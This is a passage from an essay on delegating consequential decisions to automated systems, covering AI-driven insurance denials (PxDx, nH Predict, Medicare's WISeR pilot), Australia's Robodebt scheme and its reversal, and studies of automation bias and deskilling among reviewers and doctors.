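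PxDx therefore did more than speed up work that doctors were already doing. It made it worthwhile to issue denials that nobody would have spent a doctor's time on. The gradual disempowerment argument holds that institutions treat people better when they need human labour, and here the cost of a doctor's time had protected patients in much the same way, though no one designed it to. (It had also protected any doctors who ordered pointless tests.)

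Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna denied the claim through PxDx. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside doctor reversed the decision seven months after the test. The second denial is in some ways more worrying than the first, because a doctor had apparently reviewed the case and still gave a bad reason for denying it.

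### A forecast of when a patient will go home

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth runs nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much therapy they will need and where they will go afterwards. It makes these estimates by comparing the patient with similar past patients in a database. The database covers about six million patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

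Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023 (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to end coverage, and that employees had to follow its forecasts or risk being fired.

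UnitedHealth Group denies this. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of 122 medical directors, all of whom are physicians. The company says these directors decide each case individually, without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators do use its forecast to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs to stay in the facility.

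Even if the company's account is accurate, the forecast could affect who loses coverage. Suppose two patients each need 20 days in a facility. A coordinator reviews the first patient's case on day 14 because the forecast was short, and the second's on day 21. A medical director might wrongly end coverage for the first patient, but the second has already received the care they needed. The forecast can therefore help determine which cases a medical director decides, and when, even if the director never sees it.

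Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, also cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. If so, a coordinator who let one patient stay a week past the forecast would need others to leave early to compensate. The company says that coordinators schedule reviews using their own clinical judgment. Both accounts could be true, because staff can formally have discretion and still face consequences for using it, like the Chinese judges whose drafts set off alerts.

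The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict decides coverage. Its *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is suggestive, but the company started using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, so the rise doesn't show which of them caused it.

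### A written promise that people would decide

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let two of the seven claims in *Lokken* go forward, although none of the patients had finished the four levels of appeal normally required before suing. The patients alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few who got near the end, so that hardly anyone could reach a court. Tunheim had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, and on that assumption he excused the patients from finishing the appeals because doing so would have been futile.

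The judge then dismissed five claims because federal Medicare standards displace state law on the same subject. Those claims would have required him to decide whether the denials, or the use of nH Predict, were reasonable, and federal rules already govern how Medicare Advantage insurers decide coverage.

The two surviving claims were for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents stated that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care, and didn't mention AI. The court can compare what the company did with what it wrote without deciding whether anyone's care was medically necessary. In this case, a specific promise that people would decide was easier to enforce than a general right to a reasonable decision.

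An insurer that loses such a case, or only reads about one, can also try to weaken the promise by rewording next year's documents. The current wording doesn't define what it takes for a physician to "make" a decision either. If a medical director spends two minutes on a file and accepts a coordinator's view, the company and its patients will disagree about whether the physician made the decision or only signed it. The parties to an arbitration award drafted by AI could have the same dispute about the arbitrator.

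In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to 2017, including any on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions and how it evaluated and disciplined coordinators. The company didn't have to disclose the source code. Under Elkins's (2026) *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury.

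*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) explains that the patients also want back what they overpaid for their insurance. If they succeed, the court may have to estimate how much less a policy is worth when software makes coverage decisions.

### Why a 90% reversal rate isn't a 90% error rate

The 90% error rate that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the patients' allegation that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For PxDx, Cigna predicted that 5% of people would appeal. Potter reports that across Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals.

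| Out of 10,000 denials | Appealed | Reversed | Never appealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nH Predict (alleged) | 20 | 18 | 9,980 |
| PxDx (Cigna's forecast) | 500 | unknown | 9,500 |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 1,200 | at least 960 | 8,800 |

People who appeal a denial are more likely than those who don't to have a strong case, a doctor willing to write letters, or a relative with time to spare. Some win because they send in a document that was missing the first time, so the original decision may have been right given the information the insurer had.

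The Medicare Advantage appeal figures alone don't show how many denials were wrong. The share could be anywhere from about 10% of all denials, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 98%, if every unappealed denial was a mistake, though neither extreme is likely.

Low appeal rates also let an insurer profit from its mistakes. Suppose an error in a list like Cigna's leads to 1,000 wrong denials of $200 each. If 5% of patients appeal and 80% of them win, the insurer pays a total of $8,000 to 40 people and keeps $192,000. If an employee notices the pattern and corrects the list, the company loses that $192,000. An honest insurer would correct the list anyway, but the appeals don't force it to.

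Appeals in Medicare Advantage complicate the premise that people lose the ability to challenge decisions as institutions delegate more of them. Most patients never appeal, but the appeals that are filed usually succeed, so a regulator who looked only at their outcomes might think that patients were well protected.

A more reliable check is to have independent doctors review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points, even if there were many millions of them. The doctors would disagree about some cases, especially about how much to expect of an 86-year-old husband, but those disagreements would also be useful to know about.

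### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

Many states required a company doctor to review medical denials long before 2023, and Cigna used PxDx under those laws. A former Cigna official told ProPublica that some executives thought PxDx might be a legal grey area, but that the company's lawyers approved it. If a law requires only "review", insurers can argue that a doctor's click is enough.

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that question, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Any AI tool the insurer uses in the process may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

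To comply, a physician has to find out why the treating doctor asked for the care, check that reasoning against the patient's records, and decide whether it holds for this patient. Nobody could do that for fifty patients in ten seconds. A forecast based on similar patients also couldn't by itself justify ending a nursing stay, because the woman with the broken hip may differ from them in a way that affects how long she needs care.

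But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a physician's review and lets software prepare the file. A physician could read an AI summary that recommends denial, look briefly at the records and truthfully say that they had considered everything the law lists. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, tries to address this by requiring the medical director to use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make a denial even "partly", but it's unclear whether this covers the use of a summary that leaves out the important fact.

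Regulators can find out how insurers' physicians review claims. The PxDx figures came from scorecards that Cigna already kept on its doctors. A regulator could ask every insurer how long its physicians had each file open, which documents they read, and how often they approved care that the software had flagged for denial. If physicians almost never approved flagged care, either the software would have to be extraordinarily good or the physicians would not be deciding much.

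State laws also fail to cover many patients. Large employers often fund their workers' health plans themselves, and state insurance law mostly doesn't apply to those plans. In *Lokken*, Tunheim dismissed claims brought under three states' laws that require insurers to evaluate insurance claims reasonably, and the same reasoning would probably keep SB 1120 from applying to Medicare Advantage. Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the patient's history and the physician's recommendations, and Medicare's administrators told them in 2024 that a predicted length of stay can't be the sole basis for ending care. But patients depend largely on those administrators to enforce the rules.

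### Companies that earn a share of what Medicare saves

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which administers the program, began a six-year pilot called WISeR that requires prior authorization for more than a dozen services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for wounds. A doctor can skip the request, but the claim is then reviewed before Medicare pays.

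Private technology companies carry out the reviews, and CMS encourages them to use AI. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, they earn a percentage of the savings from their reviews. Software can approve a request, but a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial, so denying care takes more work than approving it. However, the clinician reviews cases for a company that has a financial incentive to deny care.

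CMS tries to offset that incentive. It audits the companies' decisions and cuts their pay for inaccurate ones. Doctors can resubmit a denied request as often as they like, at the company's expense. A company also loses its payment if a patient later wins an appeal, but patients can appeal only a denied claim, so they must first have the treatment and risk paying for it themselves. Even if every wrongly denied patient had the treatment, and they appealed and won as often as patients in Medicare Advantage do, a company would keep its payment for about nine in ten wrong denials.

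CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies in the pilot's first three months, according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when it was supposed to decide within three. Another had sent no decision letters, and a third had "denial patterns that raise questions". In the two replies that are public, the company with the backlog took full responsibility, and the company that had sent no letters blamed technical problems that it said didn't affect clinical review.

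Lena Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued to get the records. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) concludes that the records show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. In April, according to Senator Cantwell's office, the University of Washington's hospitals were waiting 15 to 20 days for answers, and almost 100 of their patients were waiting for back injections. Waiting three weeks in pain for an approval is a loss to the patient, even though, as Hanson points out, CMS's letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed.

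The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* (October 2026), the first study of the pilot, compared the six states with the rest of the country. It found that back injections fell by 15% over the first six months and the other services by about 20%. The drop in injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because doctors learned what the reviewers wanted to see. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Their results also don't isolate the effect of AI, since a requirement to ask permission by fax might have reduced treatment just as much.

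The US Government Accountability Office concluded in May that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. Congress may still end the pilot. The government's temporary spending law expires on 11 December, and opponents could try to add a ban to the bill that replaces it.

### Automating approvals only

Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023, denying 3.2 million requests and approving about 94%. Patients whose requests were approved gained little from waiting. Software that approved the clear cases in seconds would help many people, and CMS lists automatic approval as an aim of its pilot.

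Software can also apply the same published criteria to every patient and catch treatment that patients don't need. CMS notes that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection, and that some providers bill Medicare for expensive items that don't help the patient.

These are good reasons to let software approve care and to let it flag suspicious requests. They are weaker reasons to let it deny care. A wrong approval usually wastes money, and an auditor can find it later in the payment records. A wrong denial can leave a sick person without treatment, and that person probably won't appeal. (Approvals need spot checks too, because doctors' offices will learn which codes the software accepts.)

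Insurers could afford proper human review when they deny expensive care. If a physician spent 20 minutes on each of Medicare Advantage's 3.2 million denials, the work would take about 530 full-time physicians. Twenty minutes of a physician's time is a small expense compared with a nursing stay that costs thousands of dollars.

It would make less sense for cheap tests. Cigna expected to save about $135 on each nerve test it denied, and a proper review could easily cost more than that. An insurer that had to do one for each denial would probably go back to paying for nearly all of these tests, as Cigna did before it added them to the list. Premiums would rise slightly, and some people would have tests they didn't need.

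## Australia's automated welfare debts and how they were undone

Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, used rule-based automation and no modern AI. Its central calculation was simple division. It is still a good test of whether delegated judgment is hard to take back, because it replaced a decision that trained staff used to make, and the government eventually abandoned the scheme. That took more than four years, and a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, later obtained enough internal records to explain why it took so long.

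### What caseworkers did before

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so somebody who is out of work for a few months gets help during those months. Recipients reported their earnings to the agency that paid them, which was then called the Department of Human Services. Employers separately told the tax office what each worker had earned over the year.

For years the department had compared the two figures and treated a large mismatch as a reason to investigate. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the recipient couldn't explain the difference, required the employer to supply pay records. Officers investigated about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to reveal an overpayment, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

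In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years. The department would now ask recipients to explain the mismatch themselves, mostly online. If they didn't reply, or agreed with the employer's figure, the department used income averaging, which spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had reported. Officers had seldom used averaging before, and usually when the recipient confirmed that their income had been steady. Under Robodebt it replaced the search for pay records.

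The burden of proof also shifted from the department to recipients, who now needed evidence that they didn't owe a debt, for work they had done up to five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. Staff also left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. This resembled a one-sided duty to explain, but the duty fell on the public instead of on officials. Recipients who didn't respond owed whatever the calculation produced, often with a 10% penalty.

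Many people failed to reply because the department had written to an old address or they didn't understand the letter. About 60% of people in the 2015 pilots never responded. After the full online launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

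### A false debt in numbers

Suppose a kitchen hand earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian financial year, then loses the job and lawfully claims benefits until the end of June. To keep the arithmetic simple, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar earned above that.

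| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | not claimed | A$50 |
| False overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to A$5,850, although the kitchen hand owes nothing. The 10% penalty raises the supposed debt to A$6,435, nearly all of the A$6,500 they received.

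Replying to the letter might not have helped. Some people logged on, saw the correct figure for their annual earnings and confirmed it, with no warning that the system would then average it. The error would not have occurred if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to report the financial year.

Human Services had good reason to expect such mistakes before the scheme began. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, so this doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing, but it does show that averaging rarely gave the right amount.

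### Five years of warnings

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law. Its in-house lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with that law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation, but then removed every mention of averaging from the proposal and assured Cabinet that the way overpayments were calculated would not change. Cabinet approved the proposal, and the law was not changed.

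By the end of 2016 newspapers were running many stories about wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services got a new in-house opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", and at first withheld the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for it, officials handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 raised no question about legality, and ministers cited it for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

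Some recipients won appeals. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. A lawyer at the Department of Human Services reviewed the decision and found no grounds for appeal. The department corrected that debt, as it did after other losses, but kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so later appellants probably didn't know about Carney's ruling, and other tribunal members might not have either.

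In 2018 Carney published his criticisms in an article, which helped persuade staff at Social Services to consult an outside law firm. In August the firm advised, in a draft, that the law didn't permit this kind of averaging. Officials paid the bill but never asked for a final version.

Two recipients then went to the Federal Court, whose rulings were harder to ignore. In February 2019 one of them, Masterton, challenged her debt. Human Services used other evidence to reduce it to zero, which spared the government a ruling. By then the government's own lawyers had advised that averaging couldn't establish what she owed. Deanna Amato filed a similar case in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, gave the same advice about averaging in general, and the government settled with Amato. As part of the settlement, the court declared that averaged income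 wasn't enough to establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced the end of debts based solely on averaging, and the scheme closed in June 2020.

| Warning | Date | Time until averaging ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-house legal advice | late 2014 | about 5 years |
| Carney's tribunal decision | March 2017 | 32 months |
| Outside law firm's draft | August 2018 | 15 months |
| Masterton's court case | February 2019 | 9 months |
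| Solicitor-General's opinion | September 2019 | 8 weeks |

The legal issue hardly changed over those five years, but by 2019 the government faced a judge whose ruling it couldn't limit to one person's case.

### Repaying the money

The government announced refunds in May 2020. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000, presumably because many people were pursued for money they never paid. A class action that began on the day averaging ended was settled a year later, and its members received about A$112 million in 2022.

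The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It said it had obtained more than 958,000 government documents. According to The Conversation, the commission's findings about what officials had known led the class action's members to appeal in 2024 against their earlier settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

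The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose a fixed sum should receive it by March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about eight years after the scheme closed. Refunds and compensation total roughly A$1.33 billion.

Money could undo only part of the harm. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them, and was confident that there were other such deaths.

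The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of A$565 million before the compensation agreed in 2025.

### Why the government could go back, and why it waited

Robodebt counts against the premise that reversing course costs an institution more than it is willing to pay, since the government did reverse course, at great expense. But it supports a weaker premise, that reversing course becomes more expensive the longer an institution waits. Each month that officials put off admitting the mistake, income averaging added debts that the government might have to refund.

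Candor also became riskier for individual officials. By 2018 Human Services had a new head, who asked its chief lawyer whether the scheme was lawful. The lawyer said that the legal position was strong. The Commission pointed out that a candid answer would have raised the question of why the lawyer hadn't given it in 2017.

Skill loss had little to do with the delay, because staff could still do the old work. They recalculated Masterton's debt within five days of her court application, and they regularly gathered proper evidence when the tribunal told them to. They could probably have done the same for far more people if their superiors had wanted them to. Carney and the legal aid lawyers knew the law well, and so did several people inside the two departments. Parliament had also never changed the rule about fortnightly income, so the court had a clear standard to apply.

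Records were just as important in undoing the debts. A payslip could show that a debt was wrong, and the department's files showed which debts were based on income averaging, so it knew whom to repay. The Commission used surviving emails and legal advice to establish what officials had known. Members of the class action later used those findings to win more compensation.

Caseworkers were a weaker check than one would expect from the argument that an institution's need for human labour restrains it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers in early 2016 that the process couldn't find the information needed to calculate a debt properly. A year later she wrote to the head of the department, who didn't engage with her concerns. By then the system could raise debts without her. But staff had used averaging to raise debts by hand for a year before the online launch, so the department's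 need for their labour hadn't stopped the practice either.

Robodebt was in some ways an easy delegation to reverse. Every case contained the same simple mistake, so one court declaration could settle the legal question for everybody. If a language model had instead read each person's file and written a plausible page on why they owed money, with different mistakes in different files, a court that cancelled one debt would have decided very little about the next. Robodebt also ended after only a few years, while the department still had officers who could check a debt by hand.

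(The government gave up averaging, but it didn't give up automation. Services Australia, as the department is now called, gets its income data through a newer payroll system.)

### Borrowing the rules that restrain agencies

Nicholas Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law for limits on what people hand to AI. He focuses on AI governance, a narrower subject than welfare, and asks when AI systems should help decide it, for example by setting the level of risk at which a company must test a model more thoroughly. Legislatures have long faced the same problem when they give power to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose, and courts have long had to supervise work they can't fully judge.

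Caputo's preliminary framework covers three matters:

- **When to delegate.** Delegation makes sense when the delegate is more competent at a task and has an "intelligible principle" to follow, meaning an instruction clear enough to guide and limit it. Questions of major importance need explicit permission.
- **What to delegate.** The task should be specific and limited. People might have to keep some choices, such as critical risk thresholds, or at least closely supervise them. An AI could research a threshold and propose it, while an accountable person accepts or rejects it.
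- **How to supervise.** The delegate should consider all the evidence, give its true reasons instead of inventing a justification later, and respond to comments from the people affected. A court can check whether an agency did these things even if it can't tell whether the final decision was the best one.

Australia already had much of the first rule. BTW Media notes that the law allowed computers to make benefits decisions under the control of the department's head, but that a debt still had to arise under social security law. The law also contained a clear principle, which was to use the income a person actually received each fortnight, but officials ignored it.

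Having to get Parliament's explicit permission would probably have stopped the scheme at the start. The government would have had to ask Parliament to change, retrospectively, what people had been entitled to years earlier, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme thought this would certainly have met opposition. Officials avoided asking by telling Cabinet that they didn't need new legislation. The requirement to get permission therefore needed someone outside the department to check that claim. The Commission's *Report* (2023) recommends that the proposal to Cabinet include, as an attachment, any legal advice on whether new legislation is needed.

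Keeping a person in the process would have done much less. In early 2017 the department added a manual step before the system could average anyone's income, but it used averaging for somewhere between 52% and 66% of debts in the three financial years from mid-2017. An employee who follows an unlawful rule produces the same false debt as a computer. A right to human review, like those in European law, therefore wouldn't have been enough unless the reviewer could reject the rule.

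Caputo's demand for reasons looks more useful. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. If the kitchen hand's letter had said "we divided your earnings for the year by 26", the mistake would have been obvious to the kitchen hand, and the legal problem to any welfare lawyer who saw the letter. A duty to consider all the evidence would have helped too, because the department already had the fortnightly earnings that recipients had reported at the time. The "last resort" opinion of 2017 is a good example of a justification that officials obtained after the fact.

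The department consulted no welfare groups before it launched the scheme. The Australian Council of Social Service identified the flaw within about three months of the full online launch, so it would very likely have found the flaw in a draft. But ministers had the council's letter in December 2016 and continued the scheme for almost three more years, so consultation would have worked only if the department had been required to answer the criticism.

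The existing safeguards failed mostly because the departments could get around them. The law required Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and the two departments had agreed to refer significant legal errors for possible appeal, but nobody outside the departments made them do either. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal publish its important first-level decisions, that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that an independent body audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some only in principle.

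Penalties for individuals have been light. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one of them by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The Commission referred neither for prosecution because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

Caputo's analogy does not fully cover this case, because he worries mainly that an AI delegate will pursue something other than what its users want. Robodebt's software did roughly what its designers intended, and the agency instructing it broke the law. Rules that bind only the AI would leave that agency free to do the same again with a more capable system.

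A simple addition would be to require an agency that loses a case about its method to either appeal within a fixed time or stop using the method on anyone. With a 60-day limit, Human Services would have had to choose by early May 2017. It could still have defended averaging, but only at a higher tribunal, more than two years before Amato went to court.

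## Experiments on human skill and vigilance after delegation

When the Australian government gave up income averaging, its staff could still work out a debt by hand. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, if a delegation lasts long enough, people will stop checking the machine's output and so eventually lose the ability to check it. Researchers have tested both parts of this prediction, mostly on doctors and law students. They have found fairly good evidence that people miss some of a machine's mistakes, but much weaker evidence that people lose skills.

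### Missing what the machine missed

Research on automation bias usually goes back to Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), who gave people a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. They tended to miss events that the computer failed to point out, and people without it did better on the monitoring task. Participants with the computer also followed its wrong recommendations when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

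A claims handler could miss a homeowner's hospital stay because the AI summary leaves it out, or could approve the denial even with the hospital's letter open on the screen.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. The effect of extra work supports the suspicion that judges will defer more to long drafts than to scores.

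### Law students who checked debt cases

The most realistic legal test comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the Superior Court of Los Angeles. If a company sues over a debt and the defendant doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment without hearing the other side. Defendants there respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are usually the only people who check the company's paperwork. They spend about four minutes on each file, which averages 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely.

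Researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that checks seven legal requirements and quotes the passages behind each recommendation. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Unaided students were right about 88% of the time and assisted students 94%, averaged over the seven requirements. The assisted students also spent 26% less time on each requirement.

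The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. Students working with it did only about one percentage point better, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues report that these students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some where unaided students had answered correctly. The mistakes were the assistant's own rather than planted by the researchers, so there were few for any one requirement.

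The averages also imply that students rejected some correct recommendations. In 1,000 checks, the assistant alone would make about 73 mistakes and the assisted students 63. If the students caught 40 of the assistant's 73 mistakes, 33 would remain, so the other 30 of the students' mistakes would have to come from rejecting correct recommendations. The invented tribunal's reviewers also rejected correct recommendations, but their corrections no longer made up for it.

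The assistant was more useful for defendants than the averages suggest. In 18 of the reviews, the company had asked for more money than its original complaint allowed. Assisted students noticed this 94% of the time, compared with 61% for unaided students.

This is good evidence that reviewers can work well with AI for an afternoon. It doesn't show how they would do after a year of mostly correct recommendations, which is what the argument is about. The students were also new to the task and had up to ten minutes for each case, more than twice as long as court staff usually spend.

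### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

People can also defer too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors made open-ended diagnoses from written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, even though the model alone scored 92%. Judges who saw risk scores often ignored them too.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a model. In another, doctors reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Sánchez rates the evidence of harm as weaker than the evidence of benefit because it comes from smaller or non-randomised studies.

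These results count against the simple version of the premise, in which anyone who gets good recommendations stops thinking. The reviewer's difficulty is knowing which recommendations to reject. Reviewers told to trust the machine less would reject more of its mistakes, but also more of its correct answers.

### What helps reviewers

The form of the AI's output seems to matter. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which written explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while evidence they could check made them less likely to. They also describe a trial in which 206 law students read legal complaints. The students finished 30% faster, with no measured drop in quality, when AI highlighted the important passages. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. These findings are a good reason to point officials to the hospital's letter rather than give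 them a paragraph about it.

Experiments also give some support to the dated note, in which an official decides before seeing the machine's output. In two experiments, people judged mock defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly if they saw it before making their own judgment. This may be partly due to anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, lists several studies of anchoring in legal decisions.

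Encountering AI errors might make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had come across invented citations said they checked AI output more often. But people who check more will also find more invented citations, so the survey can't show which caused which. If bad experiences do keep people alert, reviewers will become less careful as models improve, because they will see fewer errors.

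A tribunal could plant errors in drafts and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. It would make sense to start in a reviewer's first weeks, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later.

### Faster lawyers and busier courts

Any loss of skill has to be weighed against what AI adds. One of the larger trials of legal work gave 127 law students six tasks, according to accounts by LLRX (*What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, 2026) and AI World (2026). Some used a tool that looks up legal sources before it answers, some used OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and some had no AI. Productivity rose by 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. Work done with the lookup tool contained about as many invented facts and citations as work done without AI. The reasoning model deepened the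 students' analysis but introduced new fabrications. Developers have since replaced that model, so its error rate is a poor guide to the error rates of current ones.

In the largest trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT for Pakistan's trial courts and randomly assigned 1,559 working judges to three groups. The first group got the assistant and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. At the median level of exposure to judges with the assistant and specific training, a district resolved 6.3% more cases a year, or about 1,848 more. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, so the increase matters to people waiting for a ruling.

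Appeals fell slightly, which is only mildly reassuring because, as with health insurance, people may not challenge wrong decisions.

The specific training led judges to request more help with summarizing and polishing text and to ask fewer open-ended legal questions. Mehmood and colleagues consider these bounded uses more likely to preserve the judge's agency. That seems right for polishing but is less clear for summaries, which can omit an important fact.

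### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

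The researchers compared only the examinations without AI. In the three months before the clinics introduced the system, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the decline runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rate fell at all four clinics, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the decline.

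This result is striking, but other things changed at the same time. The clinics chose AI days by date, but the comparison is between two periods, which were not randomised. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. He also doubts that doctors with about 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

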